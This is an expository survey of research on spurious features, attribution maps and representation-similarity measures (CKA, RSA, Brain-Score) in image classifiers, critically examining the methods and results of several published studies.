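Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for features that classifiers use but that are not part of the object. They call a feature *core* for a class if it is always part of the object, and *spurious* if it only tends to appear with it. Their procedure had five steps:

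1. Take the 2,048 units just before the output of a "robust" ResNet-50, a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to pixels. People tend to find the units of such networks easier to interpret.
2. For each class, multiply each unit's average value on images assigned to the class by its weight for that class. Keep the five units with the highest products.
3. Show five workers each unit's top images in the class, with heatmaps and synthetic images. The majority decides whether the unit responds to the main object (core) or to a separate object or the background (spurious).
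4. Find the 65 training images of the class that activate the unit most, and use its activation maps as masks.
5. Add noise to the masked regions and measure how much a classifier's accuracy falls.

The product in step 2 is the unit's average contribution to the class score. It can be high for a unit that contributes equally to every class, so it only suggests which units influence the answer.

Workers judged 1,160 unit-class pairs covering 232 classes. They labeled 160 pairs spurious, across 93 classes. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), all five units were labeled spurious. To check that labels based on five images held for all 65 images, other workers compared the most and least strongly activating images in each spurious set. In 95% of cases, they judged that the heatmaps marked the same thing.

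For the noise test, Singla and Feizi computed

*x*′ = *x* + σ(*z* ⊙ *m*),

where *x* is the image, *z* is random noise, *m* is the mask, ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and σ sets the strength. They chose noise to avoid the misleading effects of black fill described earlier.

A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the clean images in the class "drake" (a male duck). Noise on spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Noise on the fingers in pictures of band-aids lowered accuracy by 41.5 points, and noise on the food in pictures of plates lowered it by 32.3.

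In 34 of the 93 classes, some spurious feature caused a drop at least 20 points larger than some core feature did. This criterion is lenient because it compares the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging core feature. A class could meet it even if the model relied heavily on that class's other core features. For "drake", however, every spurious feature caused a larger drop than every core feature.

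Noise also adds something to the picture without removing the water, which a person can still see. The noisy patch might push the network toward another class, or disturb it more because the patch is large. Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they matched the total amount of noise, which partly addresses the concern about size. Adding the same noise to an irrelevant part of the picture would help check whether the noise itself pushes the network toward another class.

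The 65 images are also the ones in which the feature is most prominent, so the drake result may not hold for drakes in general. The masks came from the robust network but the accuracy came from a standard one, so the experiment tests reliance on an image region rather than on a particular unit.

### Features that trigger a class on their own

A model might treat water as evidence for "duck" without classifying an empty pond as a duck. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) looked for the more serious case, a *harmful* spurious feature, which is enough to trigger the class when the object is absent.

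They also used a robust ResNet-50 but looked at combinations of units instead of single ones. For each class, they multiplied the units' values by their weights for the class, then applied principal component analysis to find the directions along which these products vary most across the class's training images. The class score is then a constant plus the sum of the components' contributions. One component for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which were fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images.

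The researchers synthesized an image for each of the top 128 components, starting from plain gray. For each class, they kept the ten images that the network assigned to that class with the most confidence. A person then checked whether the synthetic image and the top photographs mainly showed something other than the object. Checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 13 hours. After a second person's review, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

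An expanded version of Salient ImageNet found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, using looser criteria. But it missed the bird feeder, graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala". Neuhaus and colleagues explain that the five most important units for a class often respond to very similar images, while principal components are forced to differ from one another.

To test the features, researchers searched a large photo collection for pictures that show the feature without the object. All four classifiers they used labeled some pictures of feeders "hummingbird". In a few of these pictures, bees were sitting on the feeder, and the classifiers chose "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees. When nothing else in the picture has a label, "hummingbird" may be a reasonable guess for a feeder, because a classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 classes.

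The final test set has 75 images for each of 100 spurious features. The score is an AUC, which here is the chance that the model gives a class a higher probability on an image of that class than on an image with only the spurious feature. A model that ignores the feature should score close to 1.

| Model | Training images | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
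| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 2 billion captioned images, then ImageNet | 0.912 |

ImageNet-21k is larger and has many more classes, including some for the spurious features themselves, such as bird feeders and flags. A model trained on it can reduce its training loss by distinguishing the feeder from the bird.

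The test includes a picture only if at least two of four classifiers misclassified it. The scores therefore don't show how often a model labels a feeder "hummingbird" in ordinary use, and they are probably biased most against those four classifiers. The test also can't show whether a model needs the feature. A classifier could call every feeder a hummingbird and still recognize hummingbirds well among flowers. Conversely, the noise test might show that a model needs water to recognize a drake, even if that model never mistakes an empty pond for one.

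### Ablating the graffiti latent

The same test can measure the effect of removing a spurious feature from inside the model. Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class scores. In the robust ResNet-50, this raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. In the ViT-B trained only on ImageNet, the AUC rose by 0.009.

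*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* ablated SAE latents in a vision transformer. For each of seven classes with known spurious features, it used a single image containing the feature. To find the latents that mattered, it estimated each latent's effect by multiplying its difference from its median value by the gradient, the rate at which the result changes with that latent. This avoids ablating thousands of latents one by one, but it is only a linear approximation. For "freight car", the most important latents in one layer responded to graffiti, containers and wheels.

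Ablating the spurious latents raised the average AUC over the seven classes from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. The method of Neuhaus and colleagues, which uses all the training images of a class, reached an average AUC of 0.917.

The rise in AUC is good evidence that the model relies on these latents. If the ablation had only lowered the "freight car" score by the same amount on every picture, the AUC would have stayed the same. The overall accuracy is weaker evidence that the ablation had no side effects. Seven classes make up 0.7% of ImageNet, so misclassifying an extra tenth of their pictures would lower overall accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points. Accuracy on freight cars without graffiti would be a better check.

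Another experiment in the same paper shows why ablation needs a baseline. Removing the latents the method selected as important in every layer eliminated 99.6% of the class score, averaged over different numbers of latents, while removing randomly chosen latents eliminated 78%. A large drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the chosen units are special, unless removing the same number of other units causes a much smaller drop.

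### Confident answers from scattered pixels

The spurious features described so far are ones people can name, but a few scattered pixels can also be enough for a network to give a confident answer. Carter, Jain and colleagues found this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021). For each CIFAR-10 picture, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, until only 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) were left.

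A ResNet-18 trained on whole pictures classified 95.2% of them correctly, and 94.8% when it saw only the selected 5% of pixels. With a random 5% of pixels, it got 10% right, which is chance. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the selected subsets averaged 19.2%, compared with roughly 94% for people on whole pictures. Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a class in a pattern that means nothing to people.

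In a faster version of the search on ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed on average about 9% of a picture to be at least 90% confident. The selected pixels were concentrated near the borders. In a "traffic light" picture, they were in the sky.

The network may also use other pixels when it sees the whole picture. The search chooses the most favorable 51 pixels out of an enormous number of possible sets, and many other sets might work as well. Pixels chosen with one ResNet-18 gave only 25.8% accuracy in another that differed only in its random starting point, which suggests that the subsets are largely specific to the network used to choose them.

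Carter and colleagues argue that the patterns are nevertheless real regularities in the dataset, because a new ResNet-18 trained and tested only on such pixel subsets reached 95.0% accuracy. But the selection method kept the pixels that best supported the first network's prediction. The positions of those pixels can therefore reveal that prediction, and the new network may have learned to use them. A fairer test would select the pixels without using any network's prediction.

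Even so, the result is a reason not to trust an explanation just because it looks sensible. A method that favors tidy regions around the object will produce convincing maps even if the network could have made its prediction without it.

### Watermarks and attribution maps

Attribution maps owe some of their reputation to a case in which a map highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in that class, so the map seemed to show that the model was using it as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues tested whether a map would highlight a watermark even if it weren't a shortcut.

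One study trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. In the third, no pictures had it. The table shows how well the networks separated the classes, as an AUC out of 100.

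| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark tied to class | Tested with unrelated watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to class | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Unrelated | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first group of networks relied on the watermark, since they did much worse when it was no longer paired with dogs. The second group did about equally well on all three tests.

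The researchers then applied five attribution methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For each resulting map, they divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was typically about 2 for all three groups of networks when a watermark was present, and about 1 when it was absent.

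The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been tied to the class in training explained only 2–3%. The ratio was slightly higher for the networks that relied on the watermark, but someone with a single network has no matching network, trained with the watermark unrelated to the class, to compare it with.

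A simple edge filter, which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermark. Clark and colleagues then reversed the coding of brightness, so that larger numbers stood for darker pixels, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well as before. Yet for Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, watermarks now lowered the ratio instead of raising it. The researchers conclude that these maps mainly reflect how much a part of the picture stands out.

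The networks that had never seen a watermark are weaker evidence for this argument. Their maps highlighted the watermark most, but their performance also fell from 89.8 to 84.7 when watermarks appeared on the test pictures. The watermark affected their output, so a map that highlights it could be correct. The networks trained with unrelated watermarks are better evidence, because watermarks hardly affected their performance. But even these networks may have used the watermark to cancel its own effect, as in the example of the dog. If so, highlighting it would be accurate but would not reveal a shortcut.

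The study covers one standard network design with default settings. All five methods pass gradients or similar signals backward through the network, so the results may not apply to methods that change the input and measure the effect, such as RISE or the cluster masking used on CLIP.

Casper, Li and colleagues compared both kinds in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted known features in a ResNet-50 by altering a small fraction of its training images. For example, they pasted a smiley face onto random pictures and labeled them "bullfrog". The network then classified 95.8% of pictures with the smiley as bullfrogs. Because they knew what caused the error, they could check whether an attribution map highlighted it.

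Researchers tested 16 methods for mapping which parts of a picture affect a model's output. They used 100 pictures with planted patches and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. Only *occlusion*, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and four of those also work by changing the input. Only one of the ten gradient-based methods was among these six.

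This supports measuring the effect of a change rather than inferring it from gradients. But occlusion may have had an advantage here because it covers square regions of the image, which suits a compact, square patch. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, large features, and sets of features that act together.

### Finding a feature nobody suspects

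Explanations would be most useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, because someone who already suspects a watermark can remove it and measure the output without an attribution map. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the researcher has no such suspicion, using models made to rely on known artifacts. It tests attribution maps, concept activation vectors and methods that rank training images by their influence.

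None of the three was effective when the user did not know about the artifact, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest that a model relied on an artifact when it did not, which fits what Clark and colleagues later found. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a different way to score explanations for unknown artifacts and argues in its subtitle that some may be effective.

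Casper and colleagues tested whether synthetic images could help people find a planted feature without any pictures that contain it. They planted 12 features of three kinds: pasted patches, overall styles such as the texture of jellybeans, and ordinary objects. For the objects, they changed only the labels, so pictures that already contained a fork, for instance, were relabeled "cicada". Nine tools synthesized or searched for images that push the network toward the wrong class. For each tool, 100 people saw the results and chose the planted feature from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

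With the best single tool, which alters the internal values of an image generator to make misleading patches, people answered correctly 47% of the time. Showing people the images from all nine tools raised this only to 49%. Performance also varied widely between features. With the best tool, 98% of people identified the fork, but for the four styles, people who saw all nine tools' images scored between 4% and 12%, no better than guessing. Only 1% identified the fork with a close variant of the best tool.

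Feature visualization of the output unit for the wrong class led to 37% correct answers, compared with 24% for visualizations of units inside the network. Casper and colleagues suggest that a planted feature is spread over several inner units, and that many of the units they visualized had little to do with it. The way they chose the inner units may also have contributed to the lower figure. They doubled each unit's value on ordinary validation photographs and kept the ten units for which this most raised the wrong class's score. A unit that responds only to the smiley face would be at zero on almost all of those photographs, so doubling its value would have almost no effect on the score.

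These planted features should be easier to find than natural ones, because training on altered images tends to create an unusually strong link between the feature and the wrong answer. The people in the study also chose from eight options that included the correct answer, while a researcher looking for a natural shortcut has no such list.

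## Comparing representations across models

A duck unit could be an accident of one training run, but this is less likely if researchers find similar units in several networks with different designs and starting points. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) list related questions in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, such as whether networks with the same design learn similar representations when trained from different random starting points or on different datasets.

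Agreement between models is weak evidence against a confound, because the same confound often affects all of them. For example, six networks trained on photographs could all learn to detect the water around ducks instead of the ducks themselves.

### Comparing images instead of units

Networks have different numbers of units in an arbitrary order, so researchers can't compare two representations number by number. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares how two systems arrange the same images:

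1. Run the images through both systems.
2. In each system, compute the distance between the representations of every pair of images.
3. Compute the correlation between the two sets of distances.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, uses similarities instead of distances. The researcher first subtracts each unit's average over the images. In the simplest version, the similarity of images *i* and *j* is then the dot product of their representations, called *K*ᵢⱼ in one model and *L*ᵢⱼ in the other. The score is

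CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs, including each image with itself. It is 1 if the two tables of similarities are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose model A has a single unit, which detects ducks, and model B has a single unit, which detects water. A researcher compares them on four images.

| | Duck on pond | Duck on lawn | Empty pond | Empty lawn |
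|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Model B** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After subtracting the averages, every value is 0.5 or −0.5, so every similarity is 0.25 or −0.25. Two images have a similarity of 0.25 in model A if both or neither show a duck, and in model B if both or neither show water. The two tables have the same sign in 8 of their 16 entries and opposite signs in the other 8, so the products of corresponding entries sum to 0 and CKA is 0.

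Suppose the researcher instead uses more typical photographs, two of ducks on ponds and two of empty lawns. Both models output 1, 1, 0 and 0, and CKA is 1. On the 10,000 photographs from the first section, CKA would be 0.90, because for single units it is the square of their correlation, which was 0.947. The models are the same in all three cases, so the differences in CKA come from the choice of images.

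RSA also gives 1 for the ducks on ponds and empty lawns. For the balanced set, it gives −0.5 rather than 0 because four images form only six pairs. The score would approach 0 with more images of each kind.

A high CKA score is also weak evidence that two models have similar individual units. CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated, so a model with separate neurons for ducks and water can have a CKA of 1 with a model whose neurons each respond to both.

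Kornblith and colleagues chose this property deliberately. They proved that measures that also ignore any stretching of a representation, as some older ones do, cannot tell apart representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are images.

### When the images produce the agreement

Two photographs of the same pond, taken a second apart, have nearly identical pixels. Almost any network, trained or untrained, will give them similar representations. Two networks can therefore represent the same images as similar simply because the images have similar pixels.

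Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, using 20 small pictures from CIFAR-10. They made two "random" networks by adding different random noise to every weight of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, enough that little of the training probably survived. The original network and a copy they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 should have more in common than the two random networks, but in the first layer the CKA between the original and its copy was lower.

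The researchers correct for the pixels as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of images from their raw pixels, using the same measure as for the representations. Call this table *K*⁰.
2. For each model, find the multiple of *K*⁰ that best fits the model's own table *K*. This is a regression with one coefficient, α = Σ *K*⁰ᵢⱼ*K*ᵢⱼ / Σ (*K*⁰ᵢⱼ)².
3. Subtract it, leaving *K* − α*K*⁰.
4. For CKA, adjust the result so that it is again a valid table of similarities. The subtraction can produce negative eigenvalues, which no set of representations could have, so the researchers remove these and rescale the rest.
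5. Compare the two models' corrected tables with CKA or RSA as usual.

| First layer, 20 pictures | Two random networks | Original and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Corrected CKA | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The correction puts the pairs in the expected order. The two random first layers do arrange the pictures in almost the same way, so the original 0.99 was calculated correctly, but it does not show that the networks had learned the same thing.

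Cui and colleagues ran a larger test of whether the scores could distinguish trained networks from random ones. They compared the ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks, which they made by adding noise or by shuffling the weights within each layer. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs scored clearly above both kinds of random pairs when measured with corrected CKA. With ordinary CKA, none scored clearly above the noisy pairs, and 28% scored clearly above the shuffled ones.

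From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%. The researchers suggest that the deeper layers really differ because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have different classes. The correction may also work less well there, since pixel similarity explains less of what a deep layer computes.

Correcting for pixels also did little to show which networks behave alike. One test compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the most accurate of them, measuring how much each network differed from it in representations and in accuracy on distorted pictures. The correction raised the correlation between these two differences only from 0.139 to 0.145.

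### What pixel similarity misses

Photographs can share a background without having similar pixels. One pond may be blue at noon and another brown after rain, and moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel. If pixel similarity is unrelated to the presence of water, α is close to zero and the correction changes nothing. Models A and B would still have a CKA of 1 on images of ducks on ponds and empty lawns. Photographs can also share framing without having similar pixels, as when two objects of different colors are both centered.

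The correction can also remove too much. Suppose that all the ponds are blue and all the lawns green, so that pixel similarity matches model B's table exactly. If two models both detect water perfectly, subtracting pixel similarity from their tables would leave only zeros, and CKA would be 0/0. The models share a real feature, but it is also visible in the pixels. Units that detect color or brightness are especially likely to be affected. A low corrected score therefore doesn't show that two models have learned different things, so it makes sense to report both the corrected and uncorrected scores.

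Researchers who suspect a particular confound, such as water, can replace the pixel table with one built from labels, in which two images count as similar if both or neither show water. The regression then removes the similarity between representations that water explains, including in deep layers. Like the correction for reverse correlation, this method covers only the properties someone has measured. It also assumes that the confound's effect adds to the other effects. Cui and colleagues tested this assumption for pixels by adding more complex terms to the regression, and the fit hardly improved.

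### Comparing models with brains

Neuroscientists compare networks with brains using RSA, and also use regression to predict the activity of neurons from a network's units. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, combines many such comparisons into a ranking of models. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues that good scores on these comparisons do not show that a network and a brain use the same features. It borrows the example of a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but works in an entirely different way.

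Their main evidence is an experiment in which some of them trained a network on photographs with a small patch of pixels added. The patch's position revealed the object's category, so the network could classify each photograph without using the object. They then used RSA to compare the network with recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. When categories that were far apart in the monkeys' neural activity also had patches that were far apart, the network scored about as high as one trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered photographs. It scored lower with other arrangements of the patches. The patches made no difference to the score of a network trained without them.

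The researchers had to arrange the patches to match the brain data, so the experiment shows that a confound can produce a high score, not that confounds explain the scores of ordinary networks. But photographs could produce such a match without deliberate arrangement. Ducks and swans have similar shapes and usually appear on water, so a network that represented only backgrounds would place them close together, and so would a brain that represented only shapes.

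Bowers and colleagues also point out how much the scores depend on the images. Brain-Score had two benchmarks for V1, and models' scores on them correlated at only 0.42. One network scored 0.783 on one benchmark, which put it in the top 10, and 0.245 on the other, which put it outside the top 110.

Some of the images used in Brain-Score are better controlled than ordinary photographs. One of its main datasets shows objects on unrelated backgrounds and varies their size, position and orientation. Bowers and colleagues object that the benchmark averages over all these conditions. Reporting a separate score for each condition would make use of this control.

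*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with replies from other researchers. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) responded on behalf of Brain-Score in *Let's move forward*. They object that the critics offer no alternative models and reject public benchmarks, and describe plans to add new comparisons to Brain-Score. More comparisons would help if they include controlled ones and the results are not all averaged into the same score.

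In another reply, Golan, Taylor and colleagues call the choice between benchmarks and controlled experiments a false dichotomy, because both test predictions. They argue that controlled experiments allow more specific questions but depend on their designers' assumptions, while large sets of natural images are more realistic but may not distinguish between explanations. They cite Rust and Movshon on this last risk. Hermann, Nayebi and colleagues argue that a network's failure to resemble people may reflect its training task rather than its design, because networks are flexible enough to learn ImageNet even with shuffled labels.

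Several researchers who replied to Bowers and colleagues had assumed that the group wanted to abandon neural networks. Bowers and colleagues deny this in their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. They say that only three of the replies addressed the problem of confounds, and they quote Rust and Movshon on the difficulty of designing a controlled experiment with natural images.

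The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since Golan and colleagues accept that natural images may not settle the explanation. Bowers and colleagues have the better argument on the narrower question of shared features. None of these replies gives a reason to think that a single score on uncontrolled images can distinguish a feature from its confounds.

### Changing the image set

If two models' representations are similar because of the images used to compare them, the similarity should change when the images do. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) tested this with 64 vision models and 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft, textures and medical images. On each dataset, they computed CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models. They then measured how well the scores from one dataset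 correlated with those from another.

The correlation averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. So pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset tend to be relatively similar on another. The scores can still change a great deal, because the correlation would be 1 even if every pair's CKA fell by half on a new dataset.

Consistency was highest among self-supervised models, such as DINOv2, which learn from images without labels or captions. It was lowest between models trained on labels and models trained on captions. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a representation to particular categories. Another possible explanation they give is that self-supervised training tasks vary widely. A group of very different models has a wide range of similarities, which tends to raise a correlation.

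Aircraft images and medical images gave results unlike those from almost all the other datasets. Results were highly consistent across several sets of everyday photographs, which the researchers attribute to shared visual properties such as centered objects. Two such datasets are therefore not independent checks, because they may share confounds.

The study also tested the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models converge on a shared representation as they become more capable. On narrow datasets, such as those of flowers, models with similar accuracy had similar representations. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs offer more contextual cues, so models can succeed in different ways.

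### Choosing a baseline

A CKA of 0.6 is hard to interpret unless you know what unrelated networks would score. Suppose two networks give each of 20 images a list of thousands of random numbers. In both networks, every image is similar to itself and about equally unlike all the others. The two tables of similarities are therefore almost identical, and CKA is close to 1 even though the networks are unrelated. RSA avoids this problem because it leaves out each image's comparison with itself. Using more images also helps, and Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 varied images were enough for an accurate estimate on ImageNet.

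Searching for the best-matching pair of layers creates another problem. Two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs of layers, so the highest score will be high partly by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for both problems. After the correction, most of the evidence that models converge in their overall arrangement of images disappeared, but the similarity in which images are nearest neighbors remained.

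One way to make the correction is to shuffle the images. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared 17 vision models with 12 language models on 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each pair of models, it randomly shuffled which picture went with which caption 500 times, and each time took the score from the best pair of layers, as it did for the real score. The real score counts as agreement only if it exceeds at least 95% of the shuffled scores.

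Shuffling does not control for the confound that Cui and colleagues describe. It removes all agreement about the images, including agreement that comes from their pixels, so two random networks could easily pass a shuffling test. An untrained network is a better baseline because it still responds to pixel similarity. It serves the same purpose as the simple filter model did for recognition accuracy and untrained SAEs did for matching scores. In comparisons with the human brain, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, found that trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Training therefore improves the score, though some of the improvement could come from learned confounds such as water.

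### Images that make models disagree

Average scores can hide differences between models. A *metamer* of a model is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same response as a natural image at some stage of the model, though its pixels may be very different. If people cannot recognize the object in the metamer, that stage of the model is insensitive to something people need to recognize it. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* found that models with fairly similar scores on the Brain-Score benchmark differed in how recognizable their metamers were, so the benchmark did not capture most of this variation.

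Researchers can also look for images on which two models give conflicting responses. Golan and colleagues call these images *controversial stimuli* and recommend them for comparing models of human vision, because at most one of the conflicting responses can match a person's.

The same idea works for two units with the same label. The researcher puts both units' values on a common scale, subtracts one from the other for each image, and looks at the images with the largest differences in either direction. For model A's duck unit and model B's water unit, these are the 50 photographs in the first section's collection that distinguish the two readings. In that section, someone had to suspect water to find them, but here the researcher can find them just by looking at where the models disagree.

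If the two units disagree on too few photographs, the researcher can generate images that raise one unit's activation and lower the other's. As with feature visualization, any apparent difference found this way needs checking on more realistic images, such as edited photographs. The search also requires models with different confounds, since two units that both detect water will agree on every photograph.
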